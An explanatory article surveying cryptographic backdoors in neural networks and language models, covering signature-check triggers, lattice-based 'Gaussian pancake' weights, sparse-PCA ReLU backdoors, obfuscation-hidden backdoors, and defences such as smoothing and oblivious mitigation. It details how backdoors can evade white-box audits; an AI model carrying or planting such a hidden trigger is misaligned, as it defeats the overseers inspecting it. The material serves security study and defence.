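# Cryptographic and obfuscation-based backdoors in neural networks and language models

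## Backdoors in models and the cryptography used to hide them

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a change to the model that alters its behaviour on chosen inputs and leaves it almost the same on all others. A trigger is an input, or a change to an input, that activates the altered behaviour. For years, research on backdoors was mostly experimental. Some groups published ways of hiding them, others published ways of finding them, and nobody could say which side would win in the end. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave precise definitions of an undetectable backdoor, built several, and proved that no efficient test can find them as long as certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard. Most of the later theory builds on their definitions and on a few tools from cryptography.

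### The bank, the consultancy and the password

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, illustrate the threat with a bank that wants to automate its loan decisions. The bank hires an outside consultancy to train a model that predicts whether an applicant will default. Before using the model, the bank tests it on past applications and finds that its accuracy is good. But the consultancy has added a hidden mechanism that lets it get any application approved by slightly changing the applicant's salary or address, so it can sell guaranteed approvals. The bank's test misses this because it measures accuracy over typical applications, which almost never include applications with the triggering change.

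Formally, a backdoor of this kind consists of two algorithms. The first, *Backdoor*, produces the tampered model and a backdoor key, the secret that lets its holder make triggers. The second, *Activate*, takes any ordinary input x and the key, and returns an input x′ that is within a small fixed distance of x but gets a different answer from the model. The model must contain a part that decides whether an input is a trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, calls this part the verifier, a function V with V(x) = 1 on triggers and 0 on everything else. The verifier's installation channel is the route by which it gets into the model, such as through the labels of the training data or by writing the weights directly.

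The simplest verifier is a password check. A computer stores a salary as a string of bits, and changing the last few moves the salary by only a fraction of a cent. The consultancy picks a random password and builds a model that reads these low-order bits. If they match the password, the model gives whatever answer the neighbouring bits specify. Otherwise it gives its normal answer. Any given application contains a 64-bit password by accident with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, so a bank that tries ten million past applications has less than one chance in a trillion of finding the password.

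Even this crude device therefore works against a bank that only runs the model. Kalavasis and colleagues point out two faults in it. First, anybody who reads the model's code will find a comparison with a fixed string, which reveals both the backdoor and its password. Second, a customer who has bought one approval can copy the same bits into a friend's application, so the consultancy loses control of its secret. Most of the cryptography described below repairs one of these faults.

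### What a test can see, and how well it does

Whether a backdoor is hidden depends on what the defender, the person looking for it, has access to. Black-box access means the defender can only query the model and see its outputs. White-box access means the defender has the model's full description, including its architecture and weights. Some other work on attacks uses these terms for what the attacker can see, but here they always describe the defender's access. Definitions of white-box access differ slightly in what else they include. *Backdoors in ML Models*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026), adds the training data, while Kaneko adds system prompts and anything else the model needs at run time.

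Cryptographers score a test by its advantage. Let A be a test that outputs 1 when it raises the alarm, M an honestly trained model and M′ a backdoored one. The advantage of A is

|Pr[A(M) = 1] − Pr[A(M′) = 1]|.

Suppose a test flags 53 of every 100 backdoored models and 50 of every 100 honestly trained ones. Its advantage, the difference between those rates, is 0.03. If a fair coin toss decides which kind of model the test is given, the test is right 51.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor with a steady supply of models from the same source could still exploit this small advantage, because over several thousand models the difference in rates can be distinguished from chance.

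This is why cryptographers want the advantage to be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in n, where n is the security parameter, roughly the length of the secret. For example, 1/2ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰ is not. The definition concerns how the advantage shrinks as n grows, so it reveals little about whether an audit could detect the advantage at a particular n. At n = 128, 1/n¹⁰ is 2⁻⁷⁰, which no real audit would notice.

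A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every polynomial-time test has negligible advantage in distinguishing backdoored models from honest ones. It is statistically undetectable if the distributions of honest and backdoored models are so close that no test does much better than guessing, however much computing power it has. Total variation distance measures this closeness and equals the largest advantage any test can achieve. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) explain in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that if the distance is ε and the honest model is 99% accurate, the backdoored model is at least 99% − ε accurate, since a larger drop would itself distinguish the two.

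The statistical guarantee needs no assumption about which problems are hard, but it is not always stronger than the computational one. A distance of ε = 0.01 allows a quick test with advantage 0.01, which a computational guarantee would rule out.

### The tools, and what each one assumes

A **one-way function** is easy to compute and hard to invert. Given f(x) for a random x, no efficient algorithm can find an input that f maps to the same value, except with negligible probability. The existence of such functions is an assumption, though about the weakest one in cryptography. In the loan model, a one-way function fixes half of the visibility fault. The consultancy stores f(password) in the model, which applies f to the low-order bits and compares the result with the stored value. Somebody reading the code can still see a suspicious check but can't work out which bits would pass it.

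A **pseudorandom generator** stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from a truly random one. Kalavasis and colleagues use one that turns λ bits into 2λ, which can be built from any one-way function. Its output is still far from random in the statistical sense. With λ = 128, the generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible output strings, so a test with unlimited time could try every seed, list the reachable strings, and almost always tell the generator's output from a random string.

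**Digital signatures** can prevent a backdoor trigger from being reused on a different input. A signature scheme has a secret signing key, which can sign any message, and a public verification key, which anyone can use to check a signature. Without the signing key, nobody can efficiently forge a signature on a new message, even after seeing valid signatures on many messages of their choice. Like the earlier primitives, signatures exist if one-way functions do. If the backdoor requires a signature on the rest of the loan application instead of a password, a friend who copies the signature into a different application gets nothing, because it signs the wrong message. However, anyone can still see the check in the weights.

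**Learning with errors** (LWE) is a specific hard problem. Regev (2024), in *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography*, the current version of a 2005 paper, defines it as finding a secret list of n numbers from noisy linear equations modulo a prime p. For example, take n = 2, p = 17 and the secret (4, 7). An exact equation would be 3s₁ + 5s₂ = 13, since 12 + 35 = 47, which leaves remainder 13 when divided by 17. The solver instead receives 3s₁ + 5s₂ ≈ 14, which includes a small random error, and many more equations like it.

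Without the errors, Gaussian elimination recovers the secret from about n equations. With them, it fails because it adds equations together, which also adds up their errors. In the version modulo 2, Regev calculates that elimination guesses the first bit of the secret correctly with probability only 1/2 + 2^(−Θ(n)), so one would have to repeat the procedure exponentially many times to be confident of a single bit.

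His main theorem relates LWE to lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. It shows that an efficient algorithm for LWE would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating the length of the shortest nonzero vector in any lattice, even the hardest ones. People have tried for decades to solve that problem efficiently, without success.

This assumption came under new scrutiny in November 2026. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found a quantum algorithm for certain problems on *module lattices*, which have extra algebraic structure. These problems include some structured variants of LWE. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential. Anthropic reported no better classical attack on any mainstream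 lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise concludes that lattice-based cryptography is not broken. Regev's original problem uses unstructured lattices, as does the problem behind the 2022 backdoors that survive white-box inspection in random-feature networks, so the new algorithm does not invalidate the proof for those backdoors.

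**Indistinguishability obfuscation** (iO), by far the heaviest tool, rewrites circuits so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two equal-sized circuits computing the same function was the original. For example, one circuit might compute x² − 1 and the other (x − 1)(x + 1), padded to the same size. The obfuscated circuit still gives the right answer on every input. iO hides only the differences between programs that behave identically, so by itself it gives no guarantee for a clean model and a backdoored one, which differ on the triggers. Kalavasis and colleagues use a pseudorandom generator to extend the guarantee to this case, which hides the check as well as the password.

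For a long time it was unclear whether iO could exist at all. Every early construction needed new hardness assumptions made up for the purpose, and other cryptographers broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, derived it from four assumptions with longer histories:

- LWE;
- a relative of LWE in which most equations are exact and a few have arbitrarily large errors;
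- pseudorandom generators in which each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits;
- SXDH, a relative of the Diffie–Hellman assumption, on a special kind of algebraic group.

All four assumptions must hold in a strong form, against attackers who run for somewhat longer than polynomial time. A large quantum computer would break the assumption about algebraic groups, so a proof that relies on this construction covers only classical tests. Bogdanov and colleagues describe constructions that rely on iO as far from practical, so it is unrealistic to expect anyone to run a commercial language model through one.

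### Why the problems must be hard on average

A natural shortcut would be to hide the backdoor behind any famously hard problem. Kalavasis and colleagues consider an attempt that uses Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. The consultancy puts a formula into the model. An assignment that satisfies the formula is the key to the backdoor, and if no such assignment exists, the model has no backdoor. Deciding which case holds means solving SAT, which is believed to be intractable, so the bank would seem unable to tell whether its model has a backdoor.

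The worst-case hardness of SAT isn't enough to make a backdoor undetectable. Every efficient algorithm for SAT is believed to fail on some formula, but that formula may differ from one algorithm to the next. An undetectable backdoor needs a single way of generating models that defeats every efficient algorithm. A fixed satisfiable formula can't provide this, because an algorithm can have the satisfying assignment written into it. The consultancy could draw its formula at random, but worst-case hardness doesn't guarantee that a random formula is hard. Hard formulas could be so rare that the consultancy would never draw one.

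The consultancy needs average-case hardness, which means there is a way to sample problem instances so that every efficient algorithm fails on nearly all of them. Pseudorandom generators have this property by definition, since the seed is random and the guarantee covers all efficient tests. Regev's theorem is important because it shows that solving random LWE instances would mean solving lattice problems in the worst case. One of the constructions in the 2022 paper, for a simple network with random weights, lacks this kind of support. It assumes that finding a planted clique (a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random graph) is hard on average, and this assumption is not based on the hardness of a worst-case problem.

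### Five properties that are easy to confuse

People often call a backdoor "undetectable" when they mean, for example, that nobody can find a trigger or that nobody can remove the backdoor. These are separate claims that differ mainly in what the defender has available.

| Property | What the defender has | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Undetectable | A model, by queries or in full | No efficient test tells it from an honest model |
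| Non-replicable | The model and many triggered inputs | These do not help in making a new one |
| Unelicitable | The weights, but no triggered input | No efficient search finds an input that activates the backdoor |
| Defendable | The model and one input at run time | A detector *can* tell whether that input is a trigger |
| Removable | The model | A procedure *can* neutralise the backdoor, possibly without finding it |

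The top three favour the attacker, and the other two favour the defender. "Defendable" describes a whole class of functions, whereas the rest describe a particular backdoor.

A backdoor can be undetectable and still easy to replicate. A 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues gives an example in networks built on random features, where the backdoor cannot be detected by any efficient test, even with access to all the weights. The attacker activates it by adding a secret key to the input (x′ = x + key). Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover the key, then use it to activate the backdoor on other inputs.

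Someone who reads the weights may well spot the signature check, so this backdoor is not white-box undetectable. It is still unelicitable, because finding an input that triggers it would require forging a signature. The bank could therefore know for certain that its model has a backdoor but be unable to demonstrate any bad loan that results from it.

Unelicitable and non-replicable are perhaps the hardest two properties to tell apart. A backdoor that checks for a password stored behind a one-way function is unelicitable but replicable. Until somebody uses the password, nobody without it can find an input that triggers the backdoor, but anyone who sees it used once can trigger the backdoor too.

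The formal definition of non-replicability requires only that seeing triggered inputs adds nothing to what a person could already do with the model's description. The naive backdoor, with its password in plain view, technically meets this definition because anyone with the code can make triggers from the start. The property therefore means little unless triggers are also hard to find from the weights.

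A defender may be able to recognise a backdoor's trigger even when the backdoor itself cannot be detected. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who receives an input at run time and must decide whether it is the trigger, which the attacker did not get to choose. One example is a class of functions that behave like random functions except at a single special-cased input, written openly into the description. If honest models in this class also have a special case at some random point, no test on the model alone can distinguish them from a backdoored one, even with unlimited computing power. At run time, however, the defender only has to check whether the input is the special one. This contrived class was built to make a point about learning, but it shows that an undetectable backdoor need not be usable. The same defence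 need not work for classes rich enough to contain obfuscated programs.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing one's hands, which gets rid of germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there were none. Its example is a program P that should add numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user draws a random number u, has P compute x + u and y − u, and then has P add the two results. Each of the three calls fails with probability 15%, so the whole procedure fails at most 45% of the time, and a majority vote over many repetitions with fresh u is almost always right. An error planted at the pair (x, y) does no damage, even though nobody looks for it, because the procedure almost never runs P on that pair.

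The same paper distinguishes global mitigation, which outputs an entire clean model, from local mitigation, which outputs a clean answer for one input. Local mitigation is close to run-time defence, but it can return a good answer without deciding whether the input was a trigger. Both kinds of mitigation need assumptions about the ground truth, for example that the correct labels nearly follow a linear function or a polynomial. The paper presents its results as preliminary evidence about real-world models.

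The signature backdoor is much easier to defend against. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues note that if the signature has to sit in the last few coordinates of the input, the bank can overwrite those coordinates with random bits before every query. This destroys any signature, whether or not the model checks for one, but the bank has to know where a signature would go.

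## Backdoored classifiers built from digital signatures and random features

Vafa, Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, ask whether an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier or only in particular kinds. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier by adding a signature check, if the defender can only query the model. For a defender who reads every weight, they managed to hide a backdoor only in two simple kinds of network, by tampering with the random numbers that start training. Later work showed that, in at least one of those two, the key helps the attacker less than it first seemed to.

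### Adding a signature check to a finished classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a checksum that needs no cryptography. The attacker splits the input's entries into n blocks and picks a secret random bit for each block. The checksum passes if, in every block, the number of non-negative entries is odd where the secret bit is 1 and even where it is 0. A given input passes by chance with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but anyone who knows the bits can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one entry per block. When the checksum passes, the network outputs the sign of one additional entry, which the attacker sets to get the answer they want. A trigger therefore differs from the original input in at most n + 1 entries.

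Like a plain password, the checksum is visible in the network and easy to copy. A signature cures the second fault. Write the input as x = (w, y, σ), where w is the bulk of the loan application, y is a single bit and σ is a slot of n bits. If h is the original model, the backdoored model h̃ is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The backdoor key is the secret signing key. To get an application approved, the consultancy sets y to the answer it wants, signs (w, y) and writes the signature into the slot. It leaves w alone, so again at most n + 1 bits change.

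### Why queries find nothing

The models h and h̃ differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Until a test queries such an input, it gets the same answers from both models and does no better than chance at telling them apart. If the bank had an efficient query-based test that did noticeably better than chance, that test would therefore have to find valid signatures reasonably often.

A would-be forger who has only the public verification key could use that test to forge a signature. The forger can build h̃, because h̃ contains the public key and not the secret one. They run the test and answer its queries until one contains a valid signature, which is a forgery. So if nobody can forge signatures efficiently, the test can't exist.

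The forger in this argument has the whole model, including its weights. So even a defender who reads the weights can't find an input on which h and h̃ disagree, which makes the backdoor unelicitable.

### Why buying triggers doesn't help

Non-replicability takes more care, because h may have weaknesses of its own. Ordinary classifiers often have adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that the model gets wrong even without a backdoor. A customer who has bought a hundred approvals might find one by chance, so Goldwasser and colleagues prove only that the purchases don't help the customer find it.

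Suppose the customer studies their triggers and produces a new altered application that changes the model's answer. It can't contain a valid signature, because that would be a forgery, so it must exploit a weakness in h. This argument requires the signature scheme to be strongly unforgeable, meaning that nobody without the key can make a new signature, even on a message already signed. Otherwise the customer could turn one trigger into another by swapping signatures.

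But the customer could have found that weakness without buying anything. They could have generated their own key pair, put the public key into a copy of the model, signed some applications, and studied those. Any weakness they found this way would also exist in the original model, since it doesn't rely on a signature.

The result is much stronger if h has no adversarial examples to begin with. Then every application has a nearby version that the model approves, and nobody without the key can find one. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues' definition of non-replicability requires that triggers be hard to find from the model alone, which is closer to being unelicitable in the sense used above.

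### What the weights give away, and what the bank can do

Inspecting the model reveals a classifier, a circuit that verifies signatures, and a switch that selects between their outputs. Ordinary training doesn't produce signature-verification circuits, so a detector only has to look for one. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide this circuit in their main construction.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows how to make the signature-checking circuit look more like part of a trained network, but doesn't prove that this makes the backdoor any harder to detect. In one lattice-based signature scheme, verification means checking that certain sums of products of message bits and signature bits are close to given values modulo q. Because sine waves repeat, a layer of sine units can handle the modular arithmetic, and a network of depth four can do the whole check.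 Adding it to a network of depth d gives one of depth max(d, 4).

In most natural designs, the backdoor survives further training by the bank. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it would affect the model's error. No input the bank can produce passes the signature check, and a tiny change to the check's weights doesn't alter that result, so their gradients are zero and training leaves them unchanged.

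Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can protect any network from gradient descent by running three copies of it and taking a majority vote. Changing one weight affects at most one copy, which the other two outvote, so every gradient is exactly zero. A bank would presumably notice that gradient descent doesn't change its new model, so the version that freezes only the signature check seems more worrying.

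Smoothing is more promising. The bank adds random noise to the application many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and averages the outputs. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s, the smoothed model h* satisfies

|h*(x) − h*(x′)| ≤ e√2 · ‖x − x′‖ / s.

If s is much larger than the distance between an application and its triggered version, the two get nearly the same answer, whatever the attacker put in the model. But more noise also blurs real differences between applicants, which lowers accuracy. The bank also has to guess the size of the trigger in advance. An attacker who knows s can use a bigger trigger, with an error-correcting code so that the signature can still be recovered despite the noise.

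### Tampering only with the random numbers

The signature backdoor works against a bank that accepts whatever model it gets. A more careful bank would specify the architecture, the data and the training algorithm, then inspect every weight. The consultancy would then control only the random numbers.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that for some networks this is enough. A random-feature network has one hidden layer, whose incoming weights are random and stay that way. Training sets only the output weights. In the version known as random Fourier features, hidden unit i computes

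φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)),

where gᵢ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is its inner product with the input, and bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. The network's answer is the sign of the weighted sum w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_mφ_m(x).

The dishonest trainer picks a secret vector k, the backdoor key, and draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5 or −7.5. The trigger for x is x + k. The cosine above completes a full cycle each time ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ increases by 1, so adding a half-integer moves the cosine to the opposite point of its cycle and flips its sign. For example, if ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ = 0.1, then φᵢ(x) ≈ 0.81. If ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ = 3.5, adding k brings the total to 3.6, and the feature becomes about −0.81.

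This happens in every hidden unit at once, so the weighted sum changes sign too, whatever output weights the training arrived at. The only exceptions are inputs for which the sum is so close to zero that small errors in the half-integers matter, and the proof assumes there are none. (In their lecture notes, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues use whole integers instead. Adding the key then leaves every feature unchanged, which gives two distant inputs with the same output.)

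### Why nobody can see the pattern

Untampered weight vectors form a fuzzy ball in high-dimensional space. Tampered ones form a stack of thin parallel layers, which cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". The layers are visible from only one direction, as Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains. If the key has d nonzero entries, its length is 2√d and the layers are 1/(2√d) apart. For d = 100, the spacing is 1/20, while the standard deviation of the vectors in every direction is about 1. Someone who looks along a guessed direction will see an ordinary bell curve unless the guess is almost exactly right.

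The hardness assumption is **continuous learning with errors** (CLWE), a version of LWE with real numbers in place of integers modulo p. A solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a standard Gaussian vector. Either z is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1, or

z = γ⟨y, u⟩ + e (mod 1),

where u is a secret direction, γ is a known scale of at least 2√d and e is a small Gaussian error. The task is to say which. Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang proved in 2021 that an efficient algorithm for this would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for worst-case lattice problems. To get from CLWE to the backdoor, keep only the vectors y for which z is close to 1/2. These are the pancakes, with γu as the key.

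This makes the backdoor undetectable. Someone with a detector for backdoored networks could take a batch of vectors that might be honest or might be pancakes, use them as hidden-layer weights, train the output layer on the bank's data, and run the detector on the finished network. They could then tell which kind of vectors they had, which is supposed to be intractable. The argument holds for any data and any way of training the output layer, as long as the training is efficient.

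A key with no zero entries would change every part of the application. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore hide the pancakes in d randomly chosen coordinates out of D and sample the weights on the other coordinates as an honest trainer would. With D = 10,000 and d = 100, the trigger changes 100 entries and has length 20. A smaller d gives a sparser trigger but makes the underlying lattice problem easier to solve.

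Even if the bank demanded a cryptographic proof that the consultancy ran the right algorithm on the right data, the backdoored model would pass. The bank would also have to control the randomness, either by supplying it or by having several parties generate it jointly. These measures only help a bank that knows how to train the model but lacks the computers to do it.

### The ReLU version and sparse PCA

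The other network uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. It averages m such units with random incoming weights and compares the average with a threshold, and the threshold is the only thing that training sets. An honest trainer draws each weight vector from N(0, I), meaning independent entries with variance 1. The dishonest one draws it from

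N(0, I + θvvᵀ),

where v is a secret vector of length 1 with few nonzero entries and θ is a constant. This stretches the distribution along v, where the variance becomes 1 + θ, and leaves it at 1 in every perpendicular direction.

The trigger is x + λv, where the attacker chooses λ. A ReLU whose inputs are Gaussian with standard deviation s has an average output of s/√(2π). For an application x of length 1, that is about 0.40, so any useful threshold must be near that value. With θ = 1 and λ = 1.5, the input variance s² for a typical triggered application is about 1 + 1.5² × 2 = 5.5, and the average output rises to 0.94. The backdoor can only turn rejections into approvals.

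Finding v is an instance of **sparse PCA**. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which data vary most, fails here. If there are about as many hidden units as input entries, even weights without a backdoor will have a variance of about 4 in some direction by chance, so a variance of 2 along v doesn't stand out. Trying every possible set of nonzero entries is infeasible, since there are more than 10²⁴⁰ ways to choose 100 entries out of 10,000. Goldwasser and colleagues base their claim that the problem is hard on the planted clique assumption.

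They give only a sketch of the proof, and *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes this construction as preliminary. Taken literally, the construction doesn't meet their own definition of undetectability, because stretching the distribution makes the weights slightly larger overall, which a test can measure. With 10,000 hidden units and 10,000 input entries, the squared weights of an honest network add up to 100 million on average, with a standard deviation of about 14,000. A backdoor with θ = 1 raises that average by 10,000. A test that flags any network whose total is above the midpoint of the two averages has an advantage of about 0.28, which is far from negligible. The planted clique assumption doesn't rule out this test, because the form they use excludes only efficient tests that are reliably right. This one would be right about 64%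 of the time, so it would be a poor way to audit a single model.

### Does the key give its holder any special power?

Bogdanov and colleagues raise a separate objection, unrelated to detectability, that Goldwasser and colleagues never checked whether someone without the key could do just as well. Bogdanov and colleagues define a backdoor's strength as the ratio of what the key holder can achieve to the best that any efficient adversary can achieve without the key. A strength above 1 means that the key gives its holder an advantage. They report that the strength of the CLWE-based construction is below 1, meaning that anyone with the model can efficiently make stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn and don't give a derivation.

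A rough calculation makes it plausible. Moving an input by a distance r typically changes ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ by about r, and a change of 1/2 is enough to flip the sign of a cosine. The trigger in the example above has length 20, so it typically takes each cosine through many full cycles before leaving it with the opposite sign. The trigger is far longer than the changes this network is sensitive to, so someone who can see the weights has a lot of room to find a shorter one.

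Goldwasser and colleagues argued that their triggers are far smaller than the changes needed for natural adversarial examples, which are around √d. But that figure comes from a geometric argument, which Vaikuntanathan and colleagues spell out. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of all n-bit inputs, almost every input is within roughly √n bit flips of a mistake. This is only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest mistake, which may be closer.

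The proof of undetectability still holds, since pancakes are as hard to recognise as before. But undetectability implies that the keyless attack must work about equally well on honestly trained networks. Otherwise, the bank could detect the backdoor by running the attack and seeing whether it succeeds. So random Fourier networks are vulnerable to this attack whether or not anyone has tampered with them.

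That undercuts a striking claim made for the 2022 work, that nobody can certify a model as robust because a backdoored model could look exactly like a robust one. The argument is valid, but it requires the honest model to be robust, and this one isn't. The key holder's remaining advantage is convenience, because one fixed vector works on practically every application without computing anything or seeing the model. A loan applicant might still pay for that vector, but could then pass it on to friends.

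Bogdanov and colleagues make their claim only about the CLWE construction, but the ReLU network has a similar problem. Anyone can multiply an application by 2.5 without the key. This changes it by a distance of 1.5, the same as the trigger above, and raises the average to 1.00, compared with 0.94 for the trigger. The key holder's one advantage is that the trigger changes only a few entries. The signature backdoor avoids this problem if the original classifier is robust, because then only the key holder can change its answers.

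### What the 2022 work left open

None of these backdoors is both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both. They judged that indistinguishability obfuscation alone has too weak a guarantee for the obvious approach, which is to obfuscate the signature check.

The 2022 constructions also left open what happens in deep networks, where training adjusts every layer and could erase a pattern in the initial weights. There was no proof that either white-box backdoor would survive even a little gradient descent. Aleksander Mądry, a machine-learning researcher at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that proofs become much harder with many layers because each layer's behaviour affects the next. Or Zamir, one of the four people behind the constructions, suggested starting from provable backdoors in simple networks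 and adapting them to deep ones by experiment. Some of the 2026 work on image classifiers takes this approach, building on sparse PCA. Proving white-box undetectability for models in general would require a way to hide the verifier itself, whatever network contains it.

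## Hiding a backdoor in an obfuscated neural network

Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) alone could hide a signature check, because it hides only the differences between programs that behave identically. Kalavasis and colleagues found a way around this limitation. Their main theorem shows that, if one-way functions and iO exist, an attacker can take any trained network, whatever its architecture and training method, and give it a backdoor that is both non-replicable and undetectable to a defender who reads every weight, a combination that no 2022 construction achieved.

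The theorem holds only if the clean models are obfuscated too. In what Kalavasis and colleagues call the honest obfuscated pipeline, a vendor trains a model by any method, obfuscates it, and releases it. Under the theorem, nobody can distinguish this pipeline's output from that of a vendor who added a backdoor just before the obfuscation step.

### From network to circuit and back

iO works on Boolean circuits, which apply AND, OR and NOT gates to bits, whereas a neural network works with real numbers. The honest pipeline therefore converts the trained network into a circuit, obfuscates the circuit, and converts the result back into a network.

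Suppose the network f takes n numbers between 0 and 1 and returns a number between 0 and 1. The first conversion keeps the first k binary digits of each input and compiles the network's arithmetic into gates, much as a compiler turns a program into machine code. Dropping the remaining digits changes each input by at most 1/2^k. Suppose also that f is L-Lipschitz, meaning that if no input changes by more than d, the output changes by at most L·d. Then

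|f(x) − C(x)| ≤ L/2^k,

where C(x) is the circuit's output, read as a binary fraction. With L = 100 and k = 20, the bound is 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001. (Rounding the output adds a further error, but a few more output bits make that negligible.) Precision is cheap, because each extra digit halves the error. A network ten thousand times as steep would need only 14 more digits per input.

*Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) describes a simple way to obfuscate a circuit that is far too slow to use. The obfuscator lists all circuits of the same size in alphabetical order and outputs the first one that computes the same function. Two equal-sized circuits with the same function then give the same output, so nobody can tell which one the obfuscator started from. A practical scheme has to run in polynomial time. Its outputs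 for the two circuits differ, but no efficient test can match them to their origins.

Converting the circuit back into a neural network is mostly simple. On bits, AND is the minimum, OR is the maximum and NOT is 1 − a. A network of rectified linear units (ReLUs) can compute all of these, for example through max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). The hard part is reading the binary digits of a real number, because a digit switches abruptly between 0 and 1 as the number changes, while a ReLU network's output is continuous. To read the first digit of x, the network multiplies x − 1/2 by a large number 2^ℓ and clips the result to between 0 and 1. This gives 0 when x is at most 1/2 and 1 when x is at least 1/2 + 2^(−ℓ), but between those values it gives a fraction, which is not a valid digit.

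Kalavasis and colleagues handle the strips with a technique from research on the complexity of gradient descent. The network runs the circuit on 2n + 1 copies of the input, each shifted by a slightly different amount, and outputs the median. Each of the input's n coordinates can fall into a strip in at most one copy, so at least n + 1 copies are read correctly, and the median lies within the range of their outputs.

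For a circuit that came from an L-Lipschitz network, this second conversion adds an error of at most 6L/2^k. Obfuscation adds no error because it leaves the function unchanged. The total error from the round trip is therefore at most 7L/2^k, which is about 0.0007 in the example above.

### Why should a clean model be obfuscated?

The network this pipeline produces looks nothing like a trained one. A bank that opened it would find logic gates written as ReLUs and would know at once that somebody had obfuscated it, but couldn't tell whether somebody had also added a backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues object to this, pointing out that even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits, which makes those models more contrived than the ones in their own construction.

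Kalavasis and colleagues argue that vendors have good reasons to obfuscate their models. A model's weights can reveal how the vendor built it and even parts of its training data. The researchers compare obfuscating a model to Microsoft distributing Office as binary code without the source. An AI company that obfuscated its models could also let customers run them on their own computers, saving the company the cost of answering every query.

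This argument assumes a stronger guarantee than iO provides. Kalavasis and colleagues write that an obfuscated model would give its users nothing beyond what they could learn from queries. Cryptographers call that virtual black-box obfuscation, and Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve it for all programs. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) describes iO as the workable relaxation that this result did not rule out. It also cites a theorem by Goldwasser and Rothblum that efficient iO is equivalent to "best-possible" obfuscation, which means roughly that whatever the obfuscated program leaks, every other program of similar size with the same function leaks too. That is reassuring for a vendor, but the best possible obfuscation of a particular network might still leak something the vendor cares about. A vendor that mainly wants to protect its weights can keep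 the model on its own servers, as many companies already do.

The paper's better argument is that some restriction on honest training is probably unavoidable, because an attacker is unlikely to be able to plant white-box undetectable backdoors under arbitrary training procedures. When training is deterministic, for example, and the bank knows the algorithm, the data and every random number, it can compute the only possible honest network and compare it with the one it received. A white-box undetectable backdoor therefore needs some randomness to hide in. The 2022 constructions used the random weights, and this one uses the obfuscator's random choices.

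An earlier version of the paper, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Learning and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024), included the same condition less visibly, in its definition of undetectability. The definition required only that the backdoored model be indistinguishable from some rewritten version of the clean model that behaves the same way. A reader could easily have taken this to mean that the backdoored model looks like an ordinary trained network. The published version states the obfuscated pipeline as an assumption, which makes the theorem sound weaker but describes it more accurately.

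A bank can avoid this problem by refusing obfuscated models. If it accepts one, the theorem implies that it couldn't tell whether the release was faithful even if it also had the original trained network. This is because the guarantee of iO holds even against tests that use both unobfuscated circuits.

It would need something more, such as the random bits that the obfuscator used. With those, it could repeat the obfuscation and compare the results. It could also demand a cryptographic proof that the honest pipeline produced the release. In the random-feature networks of 2022, a dishonest trainer could pass such a check because it followed every step and cheated only on the random numbers. Here the attacker adds a step to the honest pipeline, and the finished model computes a function that the pipeline could not have produced, so no valid proof would exist. However, proving anything about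 a computation this large would itself take a lot of computation.

### The circuit with a hidden branch

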